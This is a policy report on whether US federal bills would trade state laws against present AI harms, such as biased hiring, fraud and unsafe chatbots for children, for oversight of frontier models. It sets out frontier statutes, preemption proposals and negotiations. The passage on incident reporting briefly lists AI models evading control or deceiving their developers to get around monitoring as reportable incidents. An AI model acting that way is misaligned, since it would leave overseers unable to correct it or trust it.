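# Trading protections against present AI harms for oversight of frontier models

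## Two kinds of AI protection and the laws that provide them

American laws on artificial intelligence (AI) protect people in two ways. Some address harm that AI systems already do to identifiable people, such as software that rejects older job applicants, a cloned voice used to defraud a pensioner of her savings, or a chatbot that reinforces a child's suicidal thoughts. Others place duties on the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, to keep those models from contributing to a disaster. Some members of Congress have proposed bills that would set national rules for the most capable models and also override state law. If such a bill weakens, delays or voids laws against present harms, legislators who vote for it trade protection against those harms for protection against disaster.

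Suppose party leaders bring a bill of this sort to a member of Congress from Illinois. The bill would require the largest AI developers to hire outside auditors every year to check their safety practices, and it would void state laws on biased hiring software, including Illinois's. She thinks the audits might help prevent something terrible. She also knows that people in her district apply for jobs through this software every day, and that they would lose one of the legal claims they can now bring when it treats them unfairly. She has to vote on both parts together. The bill is hypothetical, but Illinois has enacted a law of each kind.

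### Protections against present harms

Present-harm protections are laws against harms that AI already causes to identifiable people, which in this report means biased decisions, fraud and harm to children. Their requirements depend on whether they bind the developer, who builds the model; the deployer, a business that uses it, for instance to sort applicants or answer customers; or the user, the person who interacts with it. MultiState (2025), a firm that follows state legislation, distinguished developers from deployers to explain why a new California law aimed at developers was unusual.

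The Illinois law on hiring applies to deployers. Since January 1, 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI in recruitment, promotion, dismissal and similar decisions where the effect is to discriminate against a protected group. Employers must also give notice that they use AI for these purposes. An employer can break the rule without meaning to, and remains responsible even if an outside vendor wrote the software. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, covered the development of "high-risk" systems as well as their deployment, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

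Fraud laws mostly bind the people who use AI tools rather than the companies that make them. Pennsylvania's 2025 digital forgery law, for example, makes it a crime to create and pass off a fake likeness or voice of a real person with intent to defraud or injure. The offence becomes a felony when it is part of a scheme to take someone's money.

One law that protects children is California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to operators of companion chatbots, which are systems built to hold a continuing, human-like relationship with a user. An operator must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the child at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human, and it must take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. Someone injured by a violation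 can sue for damages. An operator may also have built the underlying model, so the same company can be a deployer under this law and a developer under another.

Many protections of this kind come from laws that never mention AI. Statutes on discrimination and fraud, for example, apply whether or not the violator used software. Lawyers call these laws of general applicability. The Illinois applicants in the example would still have them, including federal employment discrimination law, if the state's AI provision were removed.

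### Oversight of frontier models

California enacted the first state law on frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, then signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. He called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois then used it as a model. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would change it. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties without enough detail, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The rewritten text that went through the New York State Senate (2026) closely follows California's law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial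 Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, became law in July 2026.

The three laws define their main terms in nearly the same words. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A firm that sells résumé-screening software will rarely come near either threshold, although its product may run on another company's frontier model.

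The laws are meant to prevent catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

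A large developer's central duty is to write a safety framework explaining how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about one that could, and how it guards the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy). The framework must also cover models that the company uses only internally. The developer must publish it, review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days. The developer chooses its own thresholds and faces a civil penalty if it fails to follow its framework, so the protection depends a good deal on what the company was willing to promise. A shorter transparency report must accompany each new frontier model, and large developers must also use it to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk.

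Developers must report incidents to a state office within 15 days of discovery in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require notice to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model count as reportable incidents only if they result in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if no one is injured, but only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke the behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The reports are not public. New York's office will send anonymized summaries to the governor and legislative leaders every year from 2028, and Illinois will do the same for its governor and legislature from 2029.

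Illinois is the first and only state to require outside audits, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. From 2028 a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the findings, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the act, including its framework duties, but not whether the model is safe. California's legislators planned audits from 2030 but dropped them before passage, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). An earlier amendment removed the audit requirement from New York's bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. So a federal bill that requires audits offers something that supporters failed to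 get in two of the three states.

None of the three laws lets an official order a developer to stop training a dangerous model or take it off the market. The FRONTIER Act, a 2026 federal bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict work on a model after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding.

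| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
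| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Highest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

A first penalty of $1 million is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, though several violations could add up to more. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish transparency reports, but the main penalty sections in New York and Illinois apply only to large developers.

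Victims have a smaller role in enforcing these laws than in enforcing SB 243 or the Illinois hiring rule. New York and Illinois leave the main penalties to their attorneys general, and neither law gives private people a right to sue under it. But both states specified that the new duties add to any others and do not limit rights or remedies under existing law, so the job applicant in Chicago lost none of those rights when Illinois passed SB 315.

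### Where one law serves both purposes

A developer may want its chatbot to refuse to discuss suicide methods with a fourteen-year-old and to refuse to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. Both take much the same work. Engineers train the model to refuse, and testers try to break the refusals before release. One state rule requiring this training and testing would both protect children and guard against catastrophe.

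Some legislators have tried to put both kinds of protection in one bill. Rep. Daniel Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, would require frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish a "public safety and child protection plan", with one channel for reporting both kinds of incident.

This overlap matters once Congress starts to override state law. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of June 2026, would block state laws that specifically regulate the *development* of AI models, but not laws on what happens after release. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) observes that a law about how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive such a clause. A law that required changes to how a company trains, tests or designs the model before release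 would be much less certain to survive. A child-safety law that regulates the product could therefore survive while one with the same aim that regulates training is blocked.

Fraud also falls on both sides of the line. All three state laws include theft "by false pretense" by a model acting without human oversight in their definitions of catastrophic risk. An AI system that defrauded people of $1 billion in one incident would meet the definition, while ordinary fraud law would still cover the loss of one pensioner's savings.

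The words "single incident" narrow the definition considerably. If a chatbot contributed to sixty suicides in sixty homes over two years, the definition, read naturally, would not cover them, because no one incident would reach the threshold. A frontier law of the current type, however well it worked, would not replace a law like SB 243.

People often call the first family "near-term" and the second "frontier", but both labels can mislead. Near-term harms include deaths, and parents have sued chatbot companies over the suicides of their teenage children. "Frontier" does not mean distant, since frontier models had already caused real incidents by autumn 2026. The families differ in who owes the duty, how large a harm must be before the law applies, and who can go to court about it.

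### Preemption and the terms that go with it

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides state law, which is called preemption. Congress can specify in a statute which state laws it displaces. Courts also find preemption where nobody could obey both laws at once, or where the state law obstructs the federal one. States can similarly override the laws of their own cities. SB 53 overrides local rules adopted in 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves regulation of frontier models to the state.

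A federal floor is a national minimum that leaves stricter state laws standing. If Congress required audits every two years as a floor, Illinois could still require them every year. A federal ceiling bars states from requiring more, so Illinois would have to drop its yearly requirement. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the Great American AI Act would turn a floor into "a federal ceiling".

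Companies often justify a ceiling by arguing that they should not have to satisfy several regulators at once. New York and Illinois address part of this problem while keeping their own laws in force. Their agencies can designate a federal rule as equivalent to the state's requirement, and a developer that meets the federal rule then counts as complying with the state's. In New York this covers only incident reporting. In Illinois it can cover the whole act, provided that the federal rule also requires audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

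A savings clause lists the state laws that a preemption clause does not override. The one in the FRONTIER Act would preserve, among others, laws protecting minors and rules on how deployers and users employ AI. The wording of this list may matter more to the legislator from Illinois than anything else in her bill. A clause that saved state civil rights laws would probably preserve the hiring rule, but one that saved only laws protecting children would not.

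A sunset is a date on which a provision expires unless the legislature renews it. The preemption in the Great American AI Act would end after three years. The effect of a sunset depends on which parts of a bill it covers. If only the preemption expired, Illinois could presumably enforce its hiring rule again while the federal audits continued. If only the audits expired, Illinois would still be unable to enforce its rule, and the country would lose the oversight it got in exchange.

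## What makes a legislative package a trade

The bill before the legislator from Illinois is a trade because it meets three conditions: the weakening, the gain and the link. First, its preemption weakens a protection, measured against a stated baseline. Second, it gives someone something they wanted, in this case federal audits of frontier developers. Third, its sponsors offer each part because of the other, and would withdraw the audits if the preemption were removed.

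A legislative package is a trade when it gives up protections against present AI harms in exchange for oversight of frontier models. For example, a bill might void a state's rule on AI in hiring and, in return, require audits of frontier models. Without the audits, the bill would be a plain repeal. If it added the audits but left state law alone, job applicants would lose nothing. The two changes must also be linked. If a legislature loosens one AI law in March and tightens another in May for unrelated reasons, it has made two separate decisions, and people who dislike the first cannot fairly blame it on the second.

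A gain here is whatever a party to the bargain wanted, even if critics think it worthless or harmful. If only good things counted as gains, a bad bargain would not count as a bargain, and nobody could say what was wrong with it.

The link between two provisions is usually the hardest condition to establish. They may be in the same bill only because Congress passes few bills and members add what they can to those few. A trade also doesn't require a single bill, since two senators can swap votes on separate ones. Better evidence would be a negotiator's account of an exchange, a clause that makes one provision depend on the other, or a company that drops its opposition to one provision once the other is included.

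### Choosing a baseline

Suppose the federal bill voids every state law aimed at biased hiring software. Compared with current law, Illinois loses its rule, while a state that never passed one loses nothing. If the baseline is the laws that states are likely to pass, the second state may also lose a rule, because its legislature might have been about to pass one. If the baseline is no law at all, neither state loses anything, and the bill looks like pure gain.

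Looking only at current law can greatly understate what a freeze on state laws would block. If ten states have no hiring rule and each has a 20 percent chance of passing one in any given year, each has about a 49 percent chance of having passed one after three years (1 − 0.8³). A three-year freeze would therefore block roughly five laws, while a legislator who looked only at current law would count no loss in those states.

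A bill's real chances of passing are much harder to estimate. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. That is a little under 12 percent, but the count includes AI bills of every sort, and a bill that fails one year often returns the next. Utah's HB 286 is an example. It would have required large frontier developers to publish a public safety plan, plus a child protection plan for any widely used chatbot that minors could foreseeably reach. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to oppose it. Its author, Doug Fiefia, plans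 to bring it back in the coming session, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Opponents of preemption could reasonably count HB 286 in the baseline, though supporters could reasonably object.

The protections in a forecast can also be weaker than those in current law, since states repeal laws and courts strike them down. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a lighter law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the suits against the original act. Comparing a federal bill with the original act that April would have overstated what Coloradans stood to lose.

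"Current law" can mean the duties now in effect or all the duties already enacted. Illinois has enacted an audit requirement, for example, but the audits don't start until 2028. If Congress cancelled them now, no audit under way would stop, but the state would lose the future audits. The most useful baseline is therefore enacted law, including duties that haven't yet taken effect. Anyone can look it up, and companies are already planning around it. Forecasts of future laws should appear alongside it as a separate estimate, with their uncertainty stated. A comparison with no law at all doesn't fit the choice facing an Illinois legislator, whose state already has a law.

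A package's gains and losses have to be measured against the same baseline. A federal duty to publish a safety framework is entirely new compared with no law, but it adds much less to enacted law, since California already requires a framework from the same handful of companies. The additions to enacted law would be provisions such as audits outside Illinois or emergency orders. A sponsor can make almost any package look generous by measuring the gain against no law and the loss against only the few laws already in effect.

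### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium would have stopped states and cities from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, including Illinois's hiring rule. It exempted some laws, such as those that treated AI like any other technology.

The Senate was handling the bill under a procedure reserved for budget matters, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, recast the moratorium as a condition on federal money. States that wanted a share of $500 million in new funds for AI infrastructure would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws. A state could keep its laws by declining the money, although some critics thought the text also put older broadband grants at risk.

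The money was a kind of gain, and the text tied it to the concession. But it would have gone to state treasuries, and people who lost protections against biased software or abusive chatbots would have received no other protections in return. The text also placed no federal duties on frontier developers. According to Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws*, lawmakers, governors, consumer advocates and child safety groups objected that the moratorium would wipe out state protections before Congress had enacted replacements.

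The moratorium would also have held back frontier oversight. In the summer of 2025 it would not have affected any enacted frontier laws, because California, New York and Illinois had not yet enacted theirs. But it would have covered the laws that all three states enacted within about a year.

At the end of June, Cruz agreed on a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the moratorium. They cut it to five years and exempted several kinds of state law, including laws on children's online safety, deceptive practices and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness, which was important to Tennessee's musicians. But an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, so a company could have challenged a state's chatbot law in court by arguing that its burden was undue.

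Blackburn withdrew her support a day later. She said that the language would not protect the people who needed these laws most, and that technology companies could go on exploiting children, creators and conservatives. She added that Congress should not block states from protecting their citizens until it had passed laws of its own, such as the Kids Online Safety Act and a federal privacy law. Her objection to the five-year deal implied that she might accept one if Congress passed those federal protections first.

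On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium, through an amendment Blackburn had worked on with Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat. The margin overstates how much senators disliked preemption, since Cruz himself voted to strike once the compromise had collapsed, but it does show that hardly any of them wanted to be on record defending preemption with nothing to put in its place.

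### An executive order and a White House framework

President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed December 11, 2025, directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones. States with such laws would lose access to some money from BEAD, a federal broadband program. The White House said it would not target state laws meant to prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026). Laws against biased decisions had no such assurance, and the order named and criticized Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination.

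An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who runs the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made this point within days. So the order pressured states to weaken their protections themselves rather than weakening any directly. The Senate had offered states $500 million in new money. The order offered nothing new for complying, and threatened states that defied it with the loss of broadband funds they could otherwise have sought.

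The order placed no duty on frontier developers, and its task force could challenge California's SB 53 as readily as a hiring law. It put both kinds of protection at risk and did not trade one for the other.

On March 20, 2026, the White House published recommendations for a federal AI law. Lennett (2026), in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, lists what the White House asked Congress for: protections for children and tools for their parents, measures against scams, a way for people to stop unauthorized digital copies of their voice or likeness, and preemption of state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". The White House opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI broadly and did not propose any duties specific to frontier models.

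States would have kept their laws of general applicability, including those that protect children and consumers, along with zoning and control over their own use of AI. The effect on the three harms at issue here would probably have been uneven. Ordinary fraud law would have remained in force. California's SB 243 protects children but applies only to companion chatbots, so a company could have argued that it was not a law of general applicability. The Illinois hiring rule was probably most at risk, because it is specific to AI and covers neither children nor fraud.

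Unlike the executive order, the framework offered something in return for preemption, but the offer was federal protection against present harms. The administration was at that point actively hostile to state frontier duties. In February it had told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286. The White House's general assurance about child safety laws evidently did not extend to a child safety plan attached to frontier regulation.

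### June 2026: preemption in exchange for child safety

In June 2026 the administration began negotiating a deal much closer to the one Blackburn had described a year earlier. Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* reported that the White House wanted preemption of some state AI laws in exchange for supporting technology bills that members of Congress cared about. Blackburn led the talks. Her office said the package would include the Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), the NO FAKES Act and age verification requirements.

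KOSA would require online platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent listed harms to minors, such as suicide, eating disorders and sexual exploitation. The NO FAKES Act would give people a right to control digital replicas of their voice and likeness. Other accounts of the talks also included the App Store Accountability Act, which would require app stores to check users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app.

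In the trade described in Zweifel-Keegan's *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*, the states would have given up some of their power to regulate AI in return for federal child safety law. The headline could be misread to mean that Congress was about to give up children's safety. Neither side of the trade included frontier oversight.

The Next Web's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* did suggest otherwise. It described a three-year freeze on state laws, along with a federal center for AI standards and a requirement that some developers address risks before release. But the article drew on Axios reporting that had attributed all three to a separate House draft, the Great American AI Act. The Next Web seems to have merged the two proposals.

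How much the states would have lost depended on wording that the negotiators had not published. Blackburn's office said the package was not "blanket pre-emption of all laws regulating AI or child safety", and that it would displace state AI laws only on subjects the federal package covered. If so, the Illinois hiring rule was probably safe, since none of the federal bills dealt with hiring, but state laws on children and deepfakes were at risk. A parent in California might have gained KOSA's duties on platforms but, depending on how the bill defined a subject, lost SB 243's rules on chatbots, including the right to sue under them.

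Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, said in The Daily Signal's *GOP faces last chance pre-midterms to protect kids online* that preemption should reach no further than the federal protections in the same bill. He warned that some people in the White House wanted far broader preemption, and said his group would oppose a package that included it. His rule would keep Congress from preempting whole fields of state law in return for a few federal duties. It would not by itself stop Congress from replacing a strict state rule with a weak federal one on the same subject.

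The evidence of a link is stronger here than in any of the other cases. Axios reported an exchange, and Blackburn's office described one package containing both halves of it. The Daily Signal added that Meta had reportedly dropped its opposition, partly because of the preemption and partly because the app store bill could move some legal responsibility for children's safety from Meta to Apple and Google. That report is secondhand, but if the concession was offered in exchange for support, one would expect a company to change sides when it appeared. However, a White House official said that the administration had no formal position on the bills under discussion, so it is unclear how firmly it had committed to its part of the exchange.

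Several groups thought the protections offered in exchange for preemption were themselves harmful. R Street, a free-market think tank that favors some preemption, called the exchange a bad deal. It argued that KOSA's duty of care would push platforms to remove any content that could conceivably promote something as vague as anxiety, and that this violated the First Amendment. It made a similar free speech argument against age checks in app stores, and said the NO FAKES Act defined a digital replica so broadly that people could use it to take down satire and political cartoons. R Street also doubted that companies would get much in return. It predicted "Swiss cheese" preemption that would add federal rules while leaving existing state rules in place.

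The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, objected that KOSA would let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) hold platforms responsible for lawful speech and that age verification would effectively end anonymous internet use. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, feared that the FTC under Trump would use such bills to force material on abortion, sex education and LGBTQ life offline, according to Common Dreams' *Senate Panel Advances Kids Online Safety Package Despite Civil Liberties Concerns*.

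The June package was still a trade despite these objections, because Blackburn wanted KOSA and the White House wanted preemption. If the critics are right about the bills, however, the package would have harmed the public both by weakening state law and by limiting speech and privacy.

Democrats who supported KOSA refused the exchange for a different reason: they thought they could get the federal law without the concession. According to Casper (2026), in *Democratic Senators Oppose ‘Weak’ House Kids Online Safety Act*, Cantwell told reporters there was no need to tie children's safety to "bad AI policy", and Richard Blumenthal, KOSA's Democratic co-sponsor, said preemption should not be included at all.

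Events over the summer gave them some support. On June 29 the House passed its own children's package, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called the bill's preemption "appropriately narrow" because it would override only weaker state laws, according to Mondaq's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms*. Blumenthal and Cantwell were less sure, because the House had removed KOSA's duty of care and they feared that companies would use the bill's wording to defeat lawsuits under state law. On August 5 the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved KOSA, which had 75 co-sponsors and revised text from Blackburn, as Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026) reports.

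The June talks seem to have ended without an announcement. By September, Blackburn was presenting KOSA and the NO FAKES Act as standalone bills (Blackburn 2026, *Americans Are Raising the Alarm on AI Harms*). As of early December 2026, Congress had still not preempted state AI laws, with or without child safety provisions.

Other negotiators had meanwhile arrived at the trade that the legislator from Illinois faces. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would have placed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. The Great American AI Act and its successor, the FRONTIER Act, also combined frontier duties with preemption. Senate talks between Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on an AI safety bill had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan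 AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

### Losses without an exchange

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains both kinds of protection. It regulates "high-risk" systems, such as software used for hiring, lending and school admissions, and separately regulates general-purpose models, with heavier duties for the most capable. In 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, delayed the high-risk duties. The start date for uses such as hiring moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and the date for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys, moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The duties on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025, stayed in place. The Omnibus also banned AI-made child sexual abuse material and AI-made intimate imagery of people who have not consented.

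The delay weakens protection because a job applicant in Lyon who was due to get new protections in August 2026 has to wait another sixteen months. The case also shows why the baseline should include duties that have not started yet. The Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, six days before the first of the high-risk duties was due. A baseline limited to duties already in effect that day would leave out the applicant's delayed protections.

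Europe gave up its rules on bias for a while and kept its frontier rules, but the duties on general-purpose models were already law, so keeping them was no gain over enacted law and the result was not a trade in that sense. Keeping them looks like a gain only in comparison with a worse expected outcome. A group of large European companies had asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause that would have covered general-purpose models as well, and anyone who expected the request to succeed could count the survival of those duties as a gain.

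There is little sign of a link either. When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late and that some national governments had been slow to appoint enforcement authorities. Developers of general-purpose models already had a code of practice to follow, completed in July 2025. This explains, without a trade, why one set of duties was delayed and the other was not. Negotiators added the bans on abusive imagery later, so the bans cannot have been the original reason for the delay. They may have made it easier for some members of the European Parliament to vote for the whole package, but showing that would take a negotiator's account of an exchange, or evidence that members changed their votes when the bans were added.

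Events in California could also be mistaken for a trade. On September 29, 2025, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which regulates frontier models. Two weeks later he vetoed AB 1064, a bill on present harms that would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of, for example, encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexually explicit conversation.

The veto of AB 1064 did not change existing law, so children in California had the same legal protections after it as before. They lost protections only in comparison with a forecast in which the bill became law. That forecast was plausible, since both houses had passed the bill, but using it as the baseline assumes the governor's signature, which was the one step still in doubt.

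Newsom's stated reason for the veto had nothing to do with SB 53. He wrote that he supported the vetoed bill's aim, but that its restrictions were so broad that they might amount to a ban on minors using these tools, and he offered to work on a new bill in 2026. On the same day, he signed SB 243, which protects children who use companion chatbots. If he had traded away children's protections to get a frontier law, he would have had little reason to sign SB 243.

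Without more evidence of a trade than the timing, the fairer reading is that Newsom judged the two bills separately and found one of them too broad. He may have wanted to give industry groups, which were lobbying on both bills, one loss and one win. Governors don't put bargains in their veto messages, so the lack of any mention there doesn't rule this out. Evidence of a trade could include a lobbyist's account of an understanding, or signs that companies eased their opposition to SB 53 once they expected the veto.

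The table applies the three conditions to each case, with enacted law as the baseline.

| Case | Weakening | Gain | Link | Trade? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, Senate version (2025) | Yes, in states that took the money | $500 million for states; no new protection | Yes, written into the text | State law for money |
| Executive Order 14365 (December 2025) | Not directly; pressure on states | None | None; a threat to withhold funds | No |
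| White House framework (March 2026) | Yes, if Congress had followed it | Federal rules on child safety, scams and digital replicas | Probable; one set of recommendations | A proposal for one, without frontier duties |
| Blackburn talks (June 2026) | Probably; the extent depended on unpublished wording | KOSA, NO FAKES Act, age verification | Yes, as the negotiators described it | Yes, with child safety as the payment |
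| Senate draft (September 2026) | Yes, override of state AI laws | Duty of care; power to block unsafe models | Probable; both in one draft | Probably, with frontier oversight as the payment |
| EU Digital Omnibus (2026) | Yes, delays of 12 and 16 months | Bans on abusive imagery; no new frontier duties | No good evidence | No |
| California (2025) | No; only if AB 1064 counts as likely law | SB 53 and SB 243 | No good evidence | No |

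## How much state law a federal frontier bill would remove

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the federal proposals closest to the trade facing the legislator from Illinois. Their Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have blocked state laws on the development of any AI model for three years. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would indefinitely block state duties on three subjects. In November Trahan outlined a revision that would let stricter state laws stand.

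Suppose Illinois required companies that offer chatbots to minors to train those chatbots not to encourage self-harm. The rule would address a harm that children already suffer, but it would do so by regulating how developers build models. It would therefore be among the present-harm protections that a federal clause about AI development would be most likely to override.

### What the June draft offered

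The June draft ran to 269 pages, many of them about jobs, education and cybersecurity. Its frontier provisions would have required developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety frameworks much like those under California's SB 53, and to hire a federally licensed auditor who would report every six months. Illinois's auditors will check only whether a company has obeyed the law. The federal auditor would also judge whether its safeguards against catastrophic risk were adequate, according to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper.

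Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks the federal audits would have been much better than a state's. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) points out that under the Illinois law a company pays its own auditor and no agency has express power to write detailed rules for the audits. He expects auditors to compete to give their customers the least trouble. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation could have set conflict-of-interest rules and revoked the licenses of auditors who broke them. Bullock also says that Elon Musk's company xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a safety framework that describes its practices in cursory terms, and that the draft would have let the Commerce Department insist on a better one.

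Those gains depended on officials wanting to use their powers, and Bullock doubts that the current commerce secretary wants to. The draft also set no clear penalty for a company that hired an auditor, cooperated fully and then ignored the auditor's recommendations.

The draft offered much less to people facing present harms. Roll Call reported that it specified penalties for certain financial crimes committed with AI, which might have helped some fraud victims. The draft contained no child safety provisions.

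The audit duties and the preemption of state law would have expired together after three years. Because the first audit wasn't due until a year after enactment, federal auditors would have been working for only about two of the three years in which state law was preempted.

### Two readings of "specifically regulating"

The draft would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model, including the one inside a small firm's résumé-screening software. "Development" meant the work a developer does on a model before release, such as choosing training objectives, training, fine-tuning, testing and deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. States could have kept laws of general applicability, rules on released products and common-law remedies, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. A parent could still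 have sued a chatbot company for negligence, for example.

A court could apply the phrase in two ways. On a facial reading, the judge looks at what the state law's text regulates. A law that mentions training would be preempted, but a law about products offered to the public would not, even if companies had to retrain their models to comply. On a functional reading, the judge looks at what the law makes companies do. If companies can realistically comply only by changing how they train their models, the law regulates development, whatever its wording.

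No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so no precedent settles what it means. Bullock places it between two phrases found in other statutes. The federal law on junk email overrides state laws that "expressly regulate" certain email, which calls for a facial reading. Other statutes override any state law "relating to" a subject, which is far broader. He expects courts to read "specifically regulating" functionally, because they have read comparable wording that way in laws on energy, air pollution, trucking and meat.

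The meat case is *National Meat Association v. Harris*, a unanimous 2012 Supreme Court decision. A federal statute barred states from adding their own requirements for how slaughterhouses operate. California banned slaughterhouses from butchering animals that could not walk and from selling their meat. Defenders of the law argued that the sales ban regulated the meat trade, not how slaughterhouses operate. The Court answered that the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". If it stood, a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat produced any other way.

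The same reasoning could apply to chatbots. A state that cannot order a developer to train a model in a certain way might instead ban the sale of chatbots that lack that training. A judge who followed *National Meat* would probably treat the ban as an order about training.

The comparison isn't exact. Bullock concedes that the clause in the meat statute was broader, and a judge would have to give some effect both to the word "specifically" and to the draft's protection for rules on released products. Chatbot companies also have more ways to comply than the slaughterhouses had, since they can often block a harmful message with a separate filter and leave the model unchanged.

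States could not have counted on courts to resolve doubts in their favor, however. Courts used to presume that Congress did not mean to displace state law unless it clearly said so. Since 2016, as the Congressional Research Service explains, the Supreme Court has not applied that presumption where a statute contains an express preemption clause.

### Which state laws the June draft would have blocked

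Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have preempted four existing state measures besides the frontier laws. Two are from California: AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and some privacy regulations on automated decisions. The other two address present harms more directly. Texas's AI law, TRAIGA, prohibits developing a system that poses as a child while describing sexual conduct, or one intended to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes. Colorado's SB 189, which replaced the state's AI Act, covers algorithmic decisions.

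Losing the Texas provision would have been serious, but making or distributing child sexual abuse material would have remained a crime under laws that do not depend on AI. Texas would have lost a way to act against a company for building a system to produce this material before anyone used the system. In Colorado, a court might have struck down only the duties on developers and left those on businesses that use the software. As the Future of Privacy Forum notes, many state laws impose duties on both, so separating them could take years of litigation.

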